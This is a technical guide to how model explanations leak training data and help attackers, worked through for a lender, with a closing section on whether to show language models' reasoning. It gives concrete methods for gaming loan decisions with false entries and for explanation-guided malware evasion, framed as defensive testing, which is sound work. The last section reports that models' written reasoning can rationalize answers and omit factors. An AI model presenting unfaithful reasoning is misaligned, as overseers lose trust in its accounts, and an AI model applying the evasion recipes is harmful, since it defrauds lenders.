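A threshold attack uses only one number from each counterfactual. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, gave an attack model the full counterfactuals along with the target's scores, and trained it to distinguish members from non-members. On EEG data, which has 14 numeric features and records whether a person's eyes are open, adding counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Precision barely changed, rising from 70% to 71%.

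This is the most worrying result for a lender with 14 features, and the comparison comes close to measuring added leakage, since both versions use shadow models and scores. However, the accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the test set may have been unbalanced. Accuracy matches recall exactly, and in some settings with a defense it falls to 26%, far below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced test. If the members came from the 45% of records used to train the target and the non-members from the 10% held back for validation, calling every record a member would be right 82% of the time.

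Ezzeddine and colleagues also left out the simple distance attack because its success depends so much on the generator and how the features are scaled. Their result is evidence that counterfactuals can help an attacker, but it doesn't establish that distance to the boundary is the reason.

### Explanations that contain training data

Some explanations reveal which records were used in training without any estimate of distance to the decision boundary. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers including a team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compares attacks on several explanation methods using heart disease and census data. Its abstract names SHAP, LIME and DiCE, but the experiments don't include an attack on LIME.

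The attack on DiCE applies when the tool is set to return real training records as counterfactuals. The attacker requests counterfactuals for a person's record, then requests counterfactuals for each of those. If the person's own record comes back, it was in the training data. The attack was right more than 60% of the time in every test, but it did worse when the model gave most people the same decision.

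The attack on SHAP was highly accurate in every test, but the attacker needs a SHAP dependence plot for each feature as well as the person's own explanation. Each plot has one point per training record, showing the feature's value and its SHAP value. If the person's values match a point on every plot, she was almost certainly in the training data, since SHAP values are nearly unique. The lender can prevent this attack by not publishing the plots, so the result is little evidence of how risky it is to send an applicant her own SHAP values.

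An attacker who collects other people's counterfactuals may not need to query the model. Babaei and colleagues designed an attack that checks whether a person's record resembles counterfactuals issued to others. On HELOC, when the counterfactuals were real training records, it identified 4.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With most other methods of generating counterfactuals, it performed close to random guessing on the larger datasets.

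### What the lender should measure

The lender can reuse the 64 models from the previous test. For each record, it compares the distance to the decision boundary of the model under attack with the distances to the other models' boundaries, and tests whether a larger or a smaller distance indicates a training record. Without scaling, income in euros would affect the distance far more than years in the current job, so the lender should also try several ways of scaling the features. It should record a failed search as a separate result.

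Three comparisons show whether the explanation is responsible for any leak.

| Attack without the explanation | What the attacker needs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | The decision, and whether the customer repaid | Whether overfitting alone would give members away |
| Bisection | Ten decisions on points between the customer's record and one with the opposite decision | Whether withholding the explanation would help |
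| Score | The model's score, if the form shows it | Whether distance adds anything to confidence |

If the lender returns LIME explanations, it should run the distance attack with the intercept, then test what an attacker can do without it. It should also convert its results at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% into precision, assuming a realistic share of members among the records tested. That share should be much higher for an attacker who already has a customer list than for one who is checking strangers.

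The lender should also count how many of its training records would receive a counterfactual. It has repayment data only for people it lent to, and the model would probably approve many of them again. If the form explains only refusals, an attacker who submits a record the model approves learns nothing about its distance from the boundary. Only customers the model would now refuse remain exposed, and they may include many of the people who fell behind on their loans.

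## Testing whether explanations help someone evade the model

The last attacker in the lender's threat description is an applicant who expects a refusal and is willing to enter false information. She needs only one approval within 20 queries, not a copy of the model or anyone else's record.

### How an explanation narrows the search

Without an explanation, the applicant has to find out which of the 14 features to falsify. If she needs to falsify two, there are 91 pairs to try. If the refusal names the four features that counted most against her, those four form only six pairs.

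Explanations that include numbers narrow the search further. In the two-feature model from earlier, an applicant who scores 0.20 needs another 0.30 to be approved. A gradient gives her the slopes, 0.010 for each thousand euros of income and $-0.020$ for each thousand of debt. If she also knows her score, she can calculate how much to change her application: she must claim €30,000 more income or €15,000 less debt.

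She could do better than trying pairs by entering the most favorable believable value for every feature at once. If the lender approves that application, she can restore her true values one by one, keeping each one that doesn't cause a refusal. This takes at most 15 queries and requires no explanation. Compared with this attack, an explanation would mainly save her queries or help her find smaller lies, which are harder to spot.

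### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Researchers call evading inputs adversarial examples. One of the strongest methods for finding them, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for an input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_p+c\,g(x'),$$

where $g(x')$ is negative only when the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues has the same form: a distance from the original input plus a weighted penalty for not yet having the desired output. Software written for one search can therefore do the other with small changes.

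Neither search takes the correct answer into account. An adversarial example must leave that answer unchanged, so altered malware must still be malware, but a counterfactual doesn't have to. Whether a particular counterfactual is also an adversarial example depends on facts about the world that are not available to the model.

### Recourse and gaming

Recourse means getting a better decision by changing one's real circumstances, while gaming means changing the decision without changing the risk the model is supposed to predict. Suppose the lender's form asks for a job title, and the model scores managers higher.

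| What the refused applicant does | Score | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off €5,000 of debt from her wages | Rises | Falls |
| Clears the same debt with a loan from a relative, which the lender can't see | Rises | About the same |
| Writes "office manager" instead of "office clerk" | Rises | The same |

The first two applicants could be following the same counterfactual, "with €5,000 less debt, we would have approved this loan", so the lender can't always tell from an explanation whether it will lead to recourse or gaming. Rewording the job title is more clearly gaming, because it never makes anyone more likely to repay. If the new wording improves an applicant's chance of approval, the model has a weakness even if the lender never explains a decision.

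### Attackers who explain a model of their own

Much of the evidence on explanation-guided evasion comes from malware detection. In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (2020), Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues studied an attacker who couldn't see inside the target model and didn't receive its explanations. The attacker trained a separate malware classifier, used an explanation method to rank its features, and changed highly ranked features that could be altered without breaking the program.

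The researchers tried this on 97,570 malicious programs that the target had correctly detected. The table shows the share that the target then classified as harmless.

| What the attacker's model shared with the target | Features ranked at random | Features ranked by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and features | 36.4% | 37.7% |
| Features only | 11.5% | 35.1% |
| About a third of the features | 0.1% | 34.4% |

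Three other explanation methods did about as well as SHAP. The explanation adds only 1.3 percentage points to the attack's success rate in the first row, but accounts for nearly all of the attack's success in the last. However, it is unclear why changing the attacker's training data should cut the random baseline's success by two thirds, since a random ranking doesn't use that data.

The results suggest that withholding explanations would have given this target little protection. Even in the last row, the two models' SHAP rankings were very similar, with a weighted rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means an identical order), so the attacker would probably have learned little more from the target's own explanations.

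*Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested a stronger attacker, who knew everything about one Android malware detector. The attacker computed SHAP values for about 11,000 programs and combined them to choose 75 features to change. This cut the detection rate from 96.9% to 14.4%. Choosing 75 features by comparing how common they were in harmless and malicious programs cut the rate only to 76.9%. That simpler method worked much better on three other detectors, so SHAP offered less of an advantage there.

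The effect on commercial antivirus products was smaller. Of 60 engines, an average of 33.7 flagged the original malware, 27.4 flagged the versions based on the simple comparison, and 23.3 flagged those based on SHAP. Sun and colleagues report that their attack bypassed an average of 36.7 engines, but about 26 of those also missed the unaltered malware.

Neither attacker is much like the lender's applicant, who has no data for training a model and sees only her own explanation. But a loan broker who collects refusal letters from hundreds of clients could make a similar list of features that influence the lender's decisions.

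### Attackers who explain the target

In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021), Amich and Eshete applied explanation methods to the target itself. They first examined ordinary attacks on eight malware and image classifiers and found that, on average, 36% of the individual changes pushed the model back toward the correct answer. They then repeated the attacks but changed only features that LIME or SHAP identified as supporting the correct answer. The models' accuracy under attack fell by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. The further drop ranged from 0.4 points for a neural network to 29 points for an ensemble of trees that classified the same kind of malware data.

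In *EG-Booster* (2021), the same researchers used this idea to build a tool that strengthens existing attacks on image classifiers. The tool undoes changes that SHAP identifies as unhelpful. If the attack still fails, the tool changes more of the pixels that support the correct answer. On handwritten digits, it raised the success rate of a simple one-step attack from 28% to 90%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack improved only from 99.1% to 99.7%.

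The most relevant result for the lender concerns HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's decisions. On CIFAR-10, EG-Booster raised the attack's success rate from 14% to 29%. But EG-Booster also queries the model as it makes or undoes each change, which can add thousands of queries per image. Amich and Eshete didn't run the same procedure with randomly chosen pixels, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the explanations.

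In a more recent study, *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains. They attacked four models that judge how similar two pieces of compiled code are. Analysts use such models to find known vulnerabilities in software. The attacker could query the target without limit and used LIME or GNNExplainer, a method for graph-based models, to decide which instructions to change. The attack succeeded if an unrelated function chosen in advance appeared among the five closest matches in a pool of 128.

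| Target model | Success before any change | Older attack | Attack with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41–42% | 78% | 81% |
| jTrans | 49% | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 53% | 63% | 67% |
| GMN | 65–67% | 70% | 79% |

The older attack found promising instructions by removing each one in turn and measuring the effect. Using explanations to find them was up to 14 times as fast, but shortened the whole attack by less than 10%. Each success rate is based on only 100 functions, so a gain of three percentage points means three more successes. With a pool of 512, the explanations no longer helped against GMN.

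In all five studies, the attacker or the researchers computed the explanations themselves, so the studies show that explanations can help with evasion but don't measure how much releasing them helps an attacker. Quan and colleagues come closer to the lender's question, because they treat the explanations that accompany a model's results as a side channel, an unintended source of information for attackers.

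Counterfactuals can also help an attacker poison a model, which means corrupting it through its training data. According to *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (2022), Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactuals to find the features that most affected a malware classifier, then designed training samples that corrupted it. Poisoning the lender's model this way would be expensive because the attacker would have to take out real loans to get records into the repayment data.

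### How explanations help defenders

The lender can use the same methods to find weak features before an applicant does. It can compute SHAP values for its own decisions and look for features that strongly affect the score but that nobody verifies. If a better job title can add 0.08 to a score, anyone who scores at least 0.42 can get approved by rewording their job title. The lender should then verify job titles or remove them from the model.

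Sun and colleagues tested a similar approach by retraining malware detectors without the features that their SHAP-based measure ranked highest. They recommend that antivirus companies use this measure to improve their products.

Amich and Eshete's diagnosis also gives defenders information about individual features. Only 5% to 7% of the attacker's changes pushed malware classifiers toward the correct answer when the classifiers used features of the file itself, compared with 33% to 61% when they used features that recorded the program's behavior. Amich and Eshete conclude that the file features are more sensitive to individual changes. But a model that uses file features is not always easier to evade, since one such model kept 56% accuracy under attack, the highest of the eight.

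Explanations may also help detect adversarial inputs. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a detector by Gil Fidel and colleagues that uses SHAP values from a neural network's internal layers to distinguish normal inputs from adversarial ones. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites further defenses based on explanation maps. But some defenses of this kind have failed. Guanhong Tao and colleagues developed one that strengthened the neurons associated with particular attributes of an image, and Carlini showed that the attack he had developed with Wagner still worked against it.

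An attack can also distort the explanation that a human reviewer sees. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) studies classifiers for phishing links and network traffic, and warns that attacks can destabilize the SHAP explanations analysts use to assess alerts. A loan officer who uses explanations to check suspicious applications could have the same problem.

The lender can use explanations in all these ways without sending them to applicants, so the benefits to defenders are a good reason to compute explanations but a much weaker reason to release them.

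### Running the test

The lender can start with 1,000 applications that its model refused and list the features an applicant could falsify. If it checks income against payslips and gets missed payments from a credit bureau, the attack should leave both unchanged. For the other features, the lender should set a range of values that its staff wouldn't question. The applicants' real circumstances stay the same, so any approval comes from the falsified values.

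The versions of the attack should differ only in the source of their ordered list of features. Each should use the same search method and a limit of 20 queries. The search changes features in the order listed until the model approves the application, then restores as many true values as it can.

| Source of the list | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Random order | How well the search works by itself |
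| Common advice about getting a loan | Whether public knowledge is enough |
| Another refused applicant's explanation | Whether knowing the model's important features in general is enough |
| The applicant's own explanation | How much the released explanation adds |

The lender should also run the attack that starts with favorable values for every feature the attacker is allowed to change, since this may be the best attack that uses only decisions. If the lender releases counterfactuals, the attacker in the version with explanations should start by submitting the counterfactuals' suggested values, except for features that the lender verifies.

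The results should include the share of applicants approved after one, five and 20 queries, and how far their false entries are from the truth. Suppose 60% are approved after 20 queries with or without the explanation, but after five queries, 45% are approved with it and 10% without. The explanation then helps a lot if an applicant will risk only a few applications, but makes little difference to those who persist.

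If the lender releases counterfactuals, it can also count how many change only features it doesn't verify. Each such counterfactual gives a refused applicant all the false entries she needs to get approved.

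## Choosing a defence and checking that it works

If a test shows that an explanation helps an attacker, the lender can release less of it. It can also change how it trains the model, computes explanations or answers requests. The right change depends on what needs protecting: the customers whose records were used in training, the records the explainer draws on, the applicant's own data, or the model itself. A defence that protects one of these often doesn't protect the others.

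### A guarantee for training records

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what the lender releases. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001.

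The definition puts a ceiling on membership inference. Let $S$ contain every output that would make an attacker say "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta .$$

This holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring $\delta$, the ceilings are as follows.

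| $\varepsilon$ | Largest share of members an attack can find |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD. At each training step, the lender computes how each record in a random batch would change the model, caps the size of each record's change, and adds random noise to the average. The cap limits how much any one record can affect the model, and the noise hides the remaining effect.

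Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020) point out in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* that an explanation computed only from a differentially private model has the same privacy guarantee as the model. The explanation is a function of the trained model, so it falls in a given set exactly when the model is one that the function maps into that set. Differential privacy already limits how much any one training record can change the probability of that. An attacker can therefore request any number of explanations without weakening the guarantee for the training records.

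Many common explainers, including LIME's software, SHAP and some counterfactual generators, draw on reference records as well as the model. If those records come from the training data, private training of the model doesn't cover what the explanations reveal about them through this route.

### What private training costs

Liu and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their own membership attack, which used Grad-CAM heat maps to find 5.0% of CIFAR-100 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ at 1,000, the attack did no better than guessing, but the model's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points. With $\varepsilon$ at 200,000, the attack found 0.2% of members and accuracy fell by 11 points. A budget that large guarantees nothing, so the protection was only measured against this attack and might not hold against another. Even at that setting, the heat maps were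 no more informative than the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using the model.

Simpler tasks lose less accuracy. Patel and colleagues trained networks to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 83.6% without differential privacy, 81% with $\varepsilon$ at 10, 74% at 2 and 52% at 0.5, which is close to random guessing. On the EEG data, which has 14 features like the lender's, Ezzeddine and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 96% to 90% with $\varepsilon$ at 10 and 82% at 1. A lender with many more records would probably lose less, because each record would affect the average less and so need less noise to hide it.

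Ezzeddine and colleagues combined private training with active learning. In active learning, the owner trains on a small set of records and repeatedly adds those the model is least confident about. Records that the owner never trains on can't leak membership. On the EEG data, active learning alone kept the model's accuracy at 95% while using 77% of the available records, but it lowered the accuracy of their counterfactual-aided membership attack only from 77% to 72%.

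Private training seemed to help much more until the attacker received counterfactuals. With $\varepsilon$ at 3, the attack's accuracy was 27% without them and 79% with them, slightly above its accuracy against the undefended model. The test set may have been unbalanced, so these figures are open to the same doubt as the earlier ones. Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can substantially undermine differential privacy's protection.

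The generator is a more likely cause. It was NICE, which builds counterfactuals from real records, and it had access to the original dataset. Its output therefore depended on that data as well as on the private model, so the privacy guarantee didn't cover it. One version of the defence has a similar gap, because it selects records without any privacy protection and adds noise only in the training that follows. A lender that trains its model privately should use a generator that needs only the model, or train the generator privately too.

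### Changing the explanation instead of the model

A lender that can't afford the loss of accuracy can leave the model alone and alter its explanations. Ben Hmida and colleagues do this in three steps for gradient methods that have no settings to adjust:

1. Clip the values, so that none lies outside a fixed range.
2. Mask the weakest values by setting them to zero.
3. Add random noise.

Suppose an applicant's explanation gives $-0.31$ for missed payments, $-0.09$ for debt and $0.01$ for years in the job. Clipping at $\pm0.20$ changes the first value to $-0.20$, and masking values smaller than 0.02 in magnitude changes the last to 0. The noise then shifts all three slightly. Clipping removes the extreme values that can reveal who was in the training data, and masking removes faint patterns.

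For methods with their own settings, such as LIME and SHAP, *DeepLeak* instead searches for settings that leak less. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 10.3% to 0.1% for LIME and from 5.0% to zero for SHAP. Anchors on CIFAR-100 still exposed 20% of members, down from 43%. Overall, Ben Hmida and colleagues report 46.5% to 95% less leakage, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%.

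The small loss in utility is weak evidence that the explanations remain useful, because "utility" here means stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The researchers chose this measure after finding that a measure of faithfulness to the model gave erratic values. If a lender sent every applicant the same list of numbers, its explanations would be perfectly stable and leak nothing, but they would be worthless. On CIFAR-100, one hardened gradient method became 98.7% less sensitive to changes in the input, which might mean that its explanations improved or that they became nearly constant.

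The leakage figures may also be too favourable, because the published procedure looks for settings that defeat a fixed attack model. A real attacker could train a new attack on the altered explanations. Ben Hmida and colleagues say that their defence is empirical and offers no formal guarantee.

### Protecting the scores but not the explanation

MemGuard, a defence by Jinyuan Jia and colleagues, adds noise to a model's confidence scores, chosen to make an attacker's classifier give random answers about membership. Liu and colleagues tested it against their attack on CIFAR-100, with the distortion limit set high to make the defence strong. The attack still identified 2.3% to 2.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This was roughly half the share it identified without MemGuard, but about five times the share an older attack identified from undefended scores.

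MemGuard left the heat maps untouched, so the attacker still knew which pixels mattered most. A company that protects its explanations but leaves its scores exact has the reverse problem. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend testing all of a service's outputs together as well as separately.

### Private reference data

Patel and colleagues designed a way to compute LIME-style explanations without exposing the records the explainer uses. It fits the local model to the target's answers on real reference records, with nearby records counting most:

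1. Start with arbitrary feature weights.
2. Work out which change to the weights would best reduce the error on the reference records.
3. Add random noise to that change and apply it.
4. Repeat a set number of times and release the final weights.

The noise has to be large enough to hide any one record's effect on step 2. Patel and colleagues limit that effect by capping how much a record can count at each distance from the applicant. With $m$ reference records, one record changes the result of step 2 by at most a constant divided by $m$, so a lender with ten times as many reference records can add about a tenth as much noise.

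Their tests used a lot of data. With 8.8 million movie reviews and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1 for each explanation, the private method's five most influential words included an average of 3.9 of the five from ordinary LIME. With 12,156 photographs of faces, the heat maps looked meaningful only when $\varepsilon$ was above about 0.07.

Unlike private training, this method uses the protected records again for every new explanation, so each explanation uses some of the budget. If the lender allows a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 and each explanation uses 0.01, simple addition gives a limit of 100 explanations. A tighter standard calculation raises the limit to about 340 but adds one in a million to $\delta$. The limit applies to all applicants together, because they could pool their explanations. One person who sends hundreds of requests could therefore use up the budget for everyone.

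Patel and colleagues make the budget last longer by reusing explanations already released. If a new applicant closely resembles an earlier one, the service returns the earlier explanation, which uses none of the budget. Otherwise it looks for an earlier explanation that nearly fits and starts the calculation there, which takes fewer noisy steps. In a test with 4,500 requests on census data, only 73 needed the full 300 steps, and the first hundred or so requests used most of the budget. Once the budget is gone, the service can still build any number of new explanations from the old ones alone, though these are less accurate.

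The guarantee covers the reference records and gives almost no protection to the training data of an ordinary model. For training records, the effective $\varepsilon$ can grow in proportion to $m$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 with 100,000 reference records could rise into the thousands. A lender that uses the same customers for training and reference also needs private training.

### The applicant's own data

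Neither method protects the person who asked for the explanation, because a useful explanation has to depend on her record. A thief could still try to reconstruct her income and debts from a stolen SHAP report.

Allana and colleagues tested three defences against an attack that infers sensitive attributes, such as race or sex, from explanations: training the model on synthetic records, training it with differential privacy, and adding noise to the finished explanations. In the best case, the attack's success fell by 49.47% without harming the model's accuracy or the quality of the explanations. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model doesn't eliminate the risk either, because other features can stand in for it.

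Ordinary data security is the more reliable protection. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encrypting stored reports, restricting who can open them, logging access and deleting the reports after a set time. These measures don't help once an applicant has posted her own report online.

### Query limits and detection

Differential privacy doesn't keep a model secret. If the lender trains a logistic regression with differential privacy and releases its gradients, a rival can solve for the weights as easily as it could for an ordinary model.

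The most common protection against copying is to limit queries and watch for suspicious ones. PRADA, a detector that Oksuz and colleagues discuss, looks for sequences of queries spaced differently from normal customers' queries. A limit works well if an attack needs far more queries than an honest applicant makes. With a limit of 20 applications per person, the attack that needed 2.5 million queries would take 125,000 accounts, and the one that needed 1,000 would take 50. But a single account is enough to collect the 15 counterfactuals that can reveal a linear model.

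The lender can make extra accounts harder to use by checking identities before it explains a decision, though real applicants could still pool the explanations in their letters. Query limits are therefore most useful for models that are already hard to copy.

### Noise and privacy in explanations of the model

Adding noise to explanations can fail to stop extraction. Anli Yan and colleagues altered heat maps with a one-step perturbation and ran their data-free extraction attack on them. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack's accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on the house-number images and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The copied model is trained on many explanations, so errors in individual ones may matter little.

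Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy have done better. Fatima Ezzeddine, Omran Ayoub and Silvia Giordano built differential privacy into a counterfactual generator. Oksuz and colleagues report that copies trained on its counterfactuals agreed with the target model little more than copies trained without counterfactuals. The counterfactuals also kept some of their usefulness. However, the privacy guarantee covers the training records, not the model, so the lender would have to measure how well its own generator protects the model.

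### True explanations that reveal little

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents FaithfulDefense, a method that uses no noise. It works on models made of rules, such as one a lender uses to refuse anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Quoting the rule is the simplest honest explanation for a refusal, but it also shows an attacker that everyone else the rule covers would be refused.

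FaithfulDefense gives the rule along with other conditions that are true of the applicant and, where possible, of few other people. In the following made-up example, the lender refuses anyone who has debts above €20,000 and a missed payment.

| Explanation given | Past applicants it describes, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Debts above €20,000 and a missed payment | 200 |
| The same, and under two years in the current job | 60 |
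| The same, and an income below €30,000 | 15 |

Everyone who fits the last description was indeed refused, but the attacker learns about 15 people instead of 200. In mathematical terms, if $r$ is the rule and $a$ the added conditions, the method solves

$$\min_{a}\ \text{support}(r\cup a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |a|\le l,$$

where the support is the number of records that meet every condition and $l$ is the most conditions the lender is willing to add. A quick method adds whichever condition rules out the most remaining people, and usually takes under a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the lender repeats it and reveals nothing further.

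Zhong and colleagues tested this defence on three credit datasets, with up to three added conditions and attackers who sent 2,000 queries. On two of the datasets, copies made under the defence usually had more errors than copies made when the lender quoted the bare rule or added conditions at random. Sometimes they did about as badly as copies trained without explanations. The benefit was less clear on the third and smallest dataset.

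Against one type of attacker, FaithfulDefense sometimes protected the model slightly less well than LIME did after the first 1,000 queries. The attacker can predict decisions directly from true rules, but less reliably from LIME's explanations. When Zhong and colleagues treated LIME's explanations as rules, the rules wrongly predicted a refusal for 3% to 20% of the people who should have been approved.

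An attacker who knows about the added conditions can try to identify and remove them. In the example, they would resubmit the application with five years in the job. If the lender still refuses it, that condition was probably an added one, unless another rule also applies. Checking all four conditions takes four queries. The attackers in the study sent altered applications like these, but trained ordinary classifiers on the replies and didn't make this deduction.

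The padding may also mislead applicants. Someone who reads the last explanation could reasonably think that a higher income would have got her the loan, when it would have changed nothing. Zhong and colleagues answer that the lender could split its rule into narrower ones without changing any decision, and then quote one of those. That is logically possible, but Regulation B requires the factors the lender actually considered, and the GDPR requires the principles it actually applied, so a letter that names an irrelevant condition is hard to reconcile with either.

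The method also works only for models that can be written as rules. Zhong and colleagues show how to convert the additive scorecards common in lending into rules, but the method would not apply to a large neural network.

### Proving that an explanation is genuine

An applicant who can't see the lender's model has to trust that the explanation describes the model used for the decision. A dishonest lender could explain a less objectionable model, or rerun LIME with new random variants until it got a convenient explanation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets the applicant check the explanation's calculation while the model stays secret.

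Before taking any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. For each application, it then returns the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces the applicant that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, and reveals nothing else about the weights. The applicant and the lender each contribute a random number to the choice of LIME's variants, so neither can control the choice.

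Yadav and colleagues tested the system on census and credit data. For a small neural network, making a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proof was about 13 kilobytes. The network had only two layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 variants instead of its usual 5,000, so a larger model or the default settings would take more computation.

The proof reveals nothing more about the weights, but the explanation still leaks as much as it did without the proof. A rival can copy the model by collecting proved LIME coefficients. ExpProof solves a problem of trust, but the lender still needs a defence against extraction. If that defence clips values or adds noise, the lender has to include those steps in the proof, because a proof of plain LIME wouldn't match the altered numbers.

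A valid proof also does not show that the model is fair. Yadav and colleagues note that a lender could train a model that makes biased decisions but produces harmless explanations, and then commit to that model.

### Which defense protects what

| Defense | Protects | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Training records | Formal guarantee; large accuracy losses in some tests | Reference data, the applicant's data, the model |
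| Private training with active learning | Training records | Mixed results from Ezzeddine and colleagues | Counterfactual generators that use real records |
| Private local explanations | Reference records | Formal guarantee and tests by Patel and colleagues | Limited budget; training records of an ordinary model |
| Clipping, masking, noise and safer settings | Training records | 46.5–95% less leakage, on images | No guarantee; faithfulness not measured |
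| MemGuard | Training records, through scores | Failed when Liu and colleagues also used explanations | The explanation |
| Encryption, access limits and deletion | The applicant's data | Standard security practice | Reports that applicants share |
| Query limits and detection | The model | Indirect | Attacks with few queries or many accounts |
| Private counterfactuals | Training records; the model as a side effect | Extraction fell toward the level without counterfactuals | Other explanations; no guarantee for the model |
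| Simple perturbation of heat maps | The model | Changed the attack's accuracy by under one point | Nearly everything |
| FaithfulDefense | The model | Worked on two of three credit datasets | Rule-based models only; padding can mislead |
| ExpProof | The applicant's trust in the explanation | Formal guarantee; tests on small models | All leakage through the explanation itself |

### Testing again with an attacker who knows the defense

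The lender should assume that the attacker knows the defence and its settings. It should then repeat the relevant tests from the earlier sections, retraining every attack on defended explanations. For membership inference, the shadow models need the same defence as the target. Otherwise, the defence may appear to work only because the attack was trained on undefended explanations.

A defence that adds noise needs a separate check, because an attacker can reduce the noise by averaging repeated replies. If the noise in each value has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, averaging $n$ independent replies reduces it to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so a hundred replies cut the noise to a tenth.

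Storing each explanation and returning the same one for a repeated application stops the simplest version of this attack. The attacker can still raise the stated income by €1 each time and get nearly the same explanation with new noise. Reusing explanations for similar applicants, as Patel and colleagues do, prevents this too.

Some attackers don't need to repeat anything. In the earlier SHAP example, a rival worked out the weight on income from two applications with incomes €25,000 apart. If the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each SHAP value, the error in that weight is about

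$$\frac{\sqrt2\times0.01}{25}\approx0.0006,$$

or 6% of the true weight of 0.010. If the rival chooses incomes €250,000 apart, the error falls to 0.6% with the same two queries. The lender should therefore let the attacker choose inputs that make the noise matter least, and reject implausible applications before explaining them.

The re-test should also let the attacker pool results from several accounts and combine the defended explanation with decisions, any scores, and explanations they derive themselves. Each version of the re-test should stay within the query budget in the lender's threat description, so that queries used for averaging can't also be used for something else.

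If the lender uses differential privacy, running an attack can expose a mistake, though it can't confirm the guarantee. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, no attack should find more than about 0.27% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is about 27 members in a test with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. If the attack finds 200 at that rate, the lender has probably made an error in the training code or let the explainer use unprotected records.

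The lender should check the explanations as well as the attacks at every setting it tries. It can count how many applicants still get the same main reason as before, and how many counterfactuals still lead to approval when submitted. It should choose the weakest setting at which the attacker does no better than with decisions alone, since any further noise makes the explanations worse for applicants without reducing the attacker's success any further.

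## Deciding how much of a language model's reasoning to show

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The company that runs such a model can show users this text, show a summary of it, or hide it. Text that helps a user check an answer may also help a competitor copy the model.

LIME explains a prediction after the fact by probing the finished model from outside. A language model writes its reasoning first and then uses that text as input when it produces the answer, so the reasoning can affect the result. But *RECAST* (2026) cites research from 2023 which found that reasoning text can rationalize an answer and omit features that influenced it. Suppose the lender had a language model assess applications, and its reasoning for a refusal mentioned only missed payments. If changing the applicant's postcode reversed the decision, the reasoning had left out a factor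 that influenced it.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) examined reasoning that users don't normally see, produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus models on competition mathematics. In nine of 18 cases, the reasoning gave the answer before deriving it, so the derivation can't have been the answer's only source.

Unfaithful reasoning can mislead a user, but it may still be useful to someone training a copy, who only needs text that teaches the copy to solve problems.

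### What the providers show

Developers' software queries these models through an interface called an API. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's full reasoning. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text by default. They may also refuse requests to put their internal reasoning in the answer.

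Anthropic says that it summarizes reasoning to prevent misuse, and that omitting the summary lets the answer start sooner. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. The company used to show more of the reasoning. According to *Extended thinking*, a 2025 version of Anthropic's guide, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models had to contact the sales team.

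OpenAI also hides the full reasoning. Its API can return the reasoning in encrypted form, which customers can't read, so that a later request can continue from it. Developers can also ask for a summary. A forum thread titled *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* quotes OpenAI's API reference, which describes the summary as useful for debugging and for understanding the model's reasoning.

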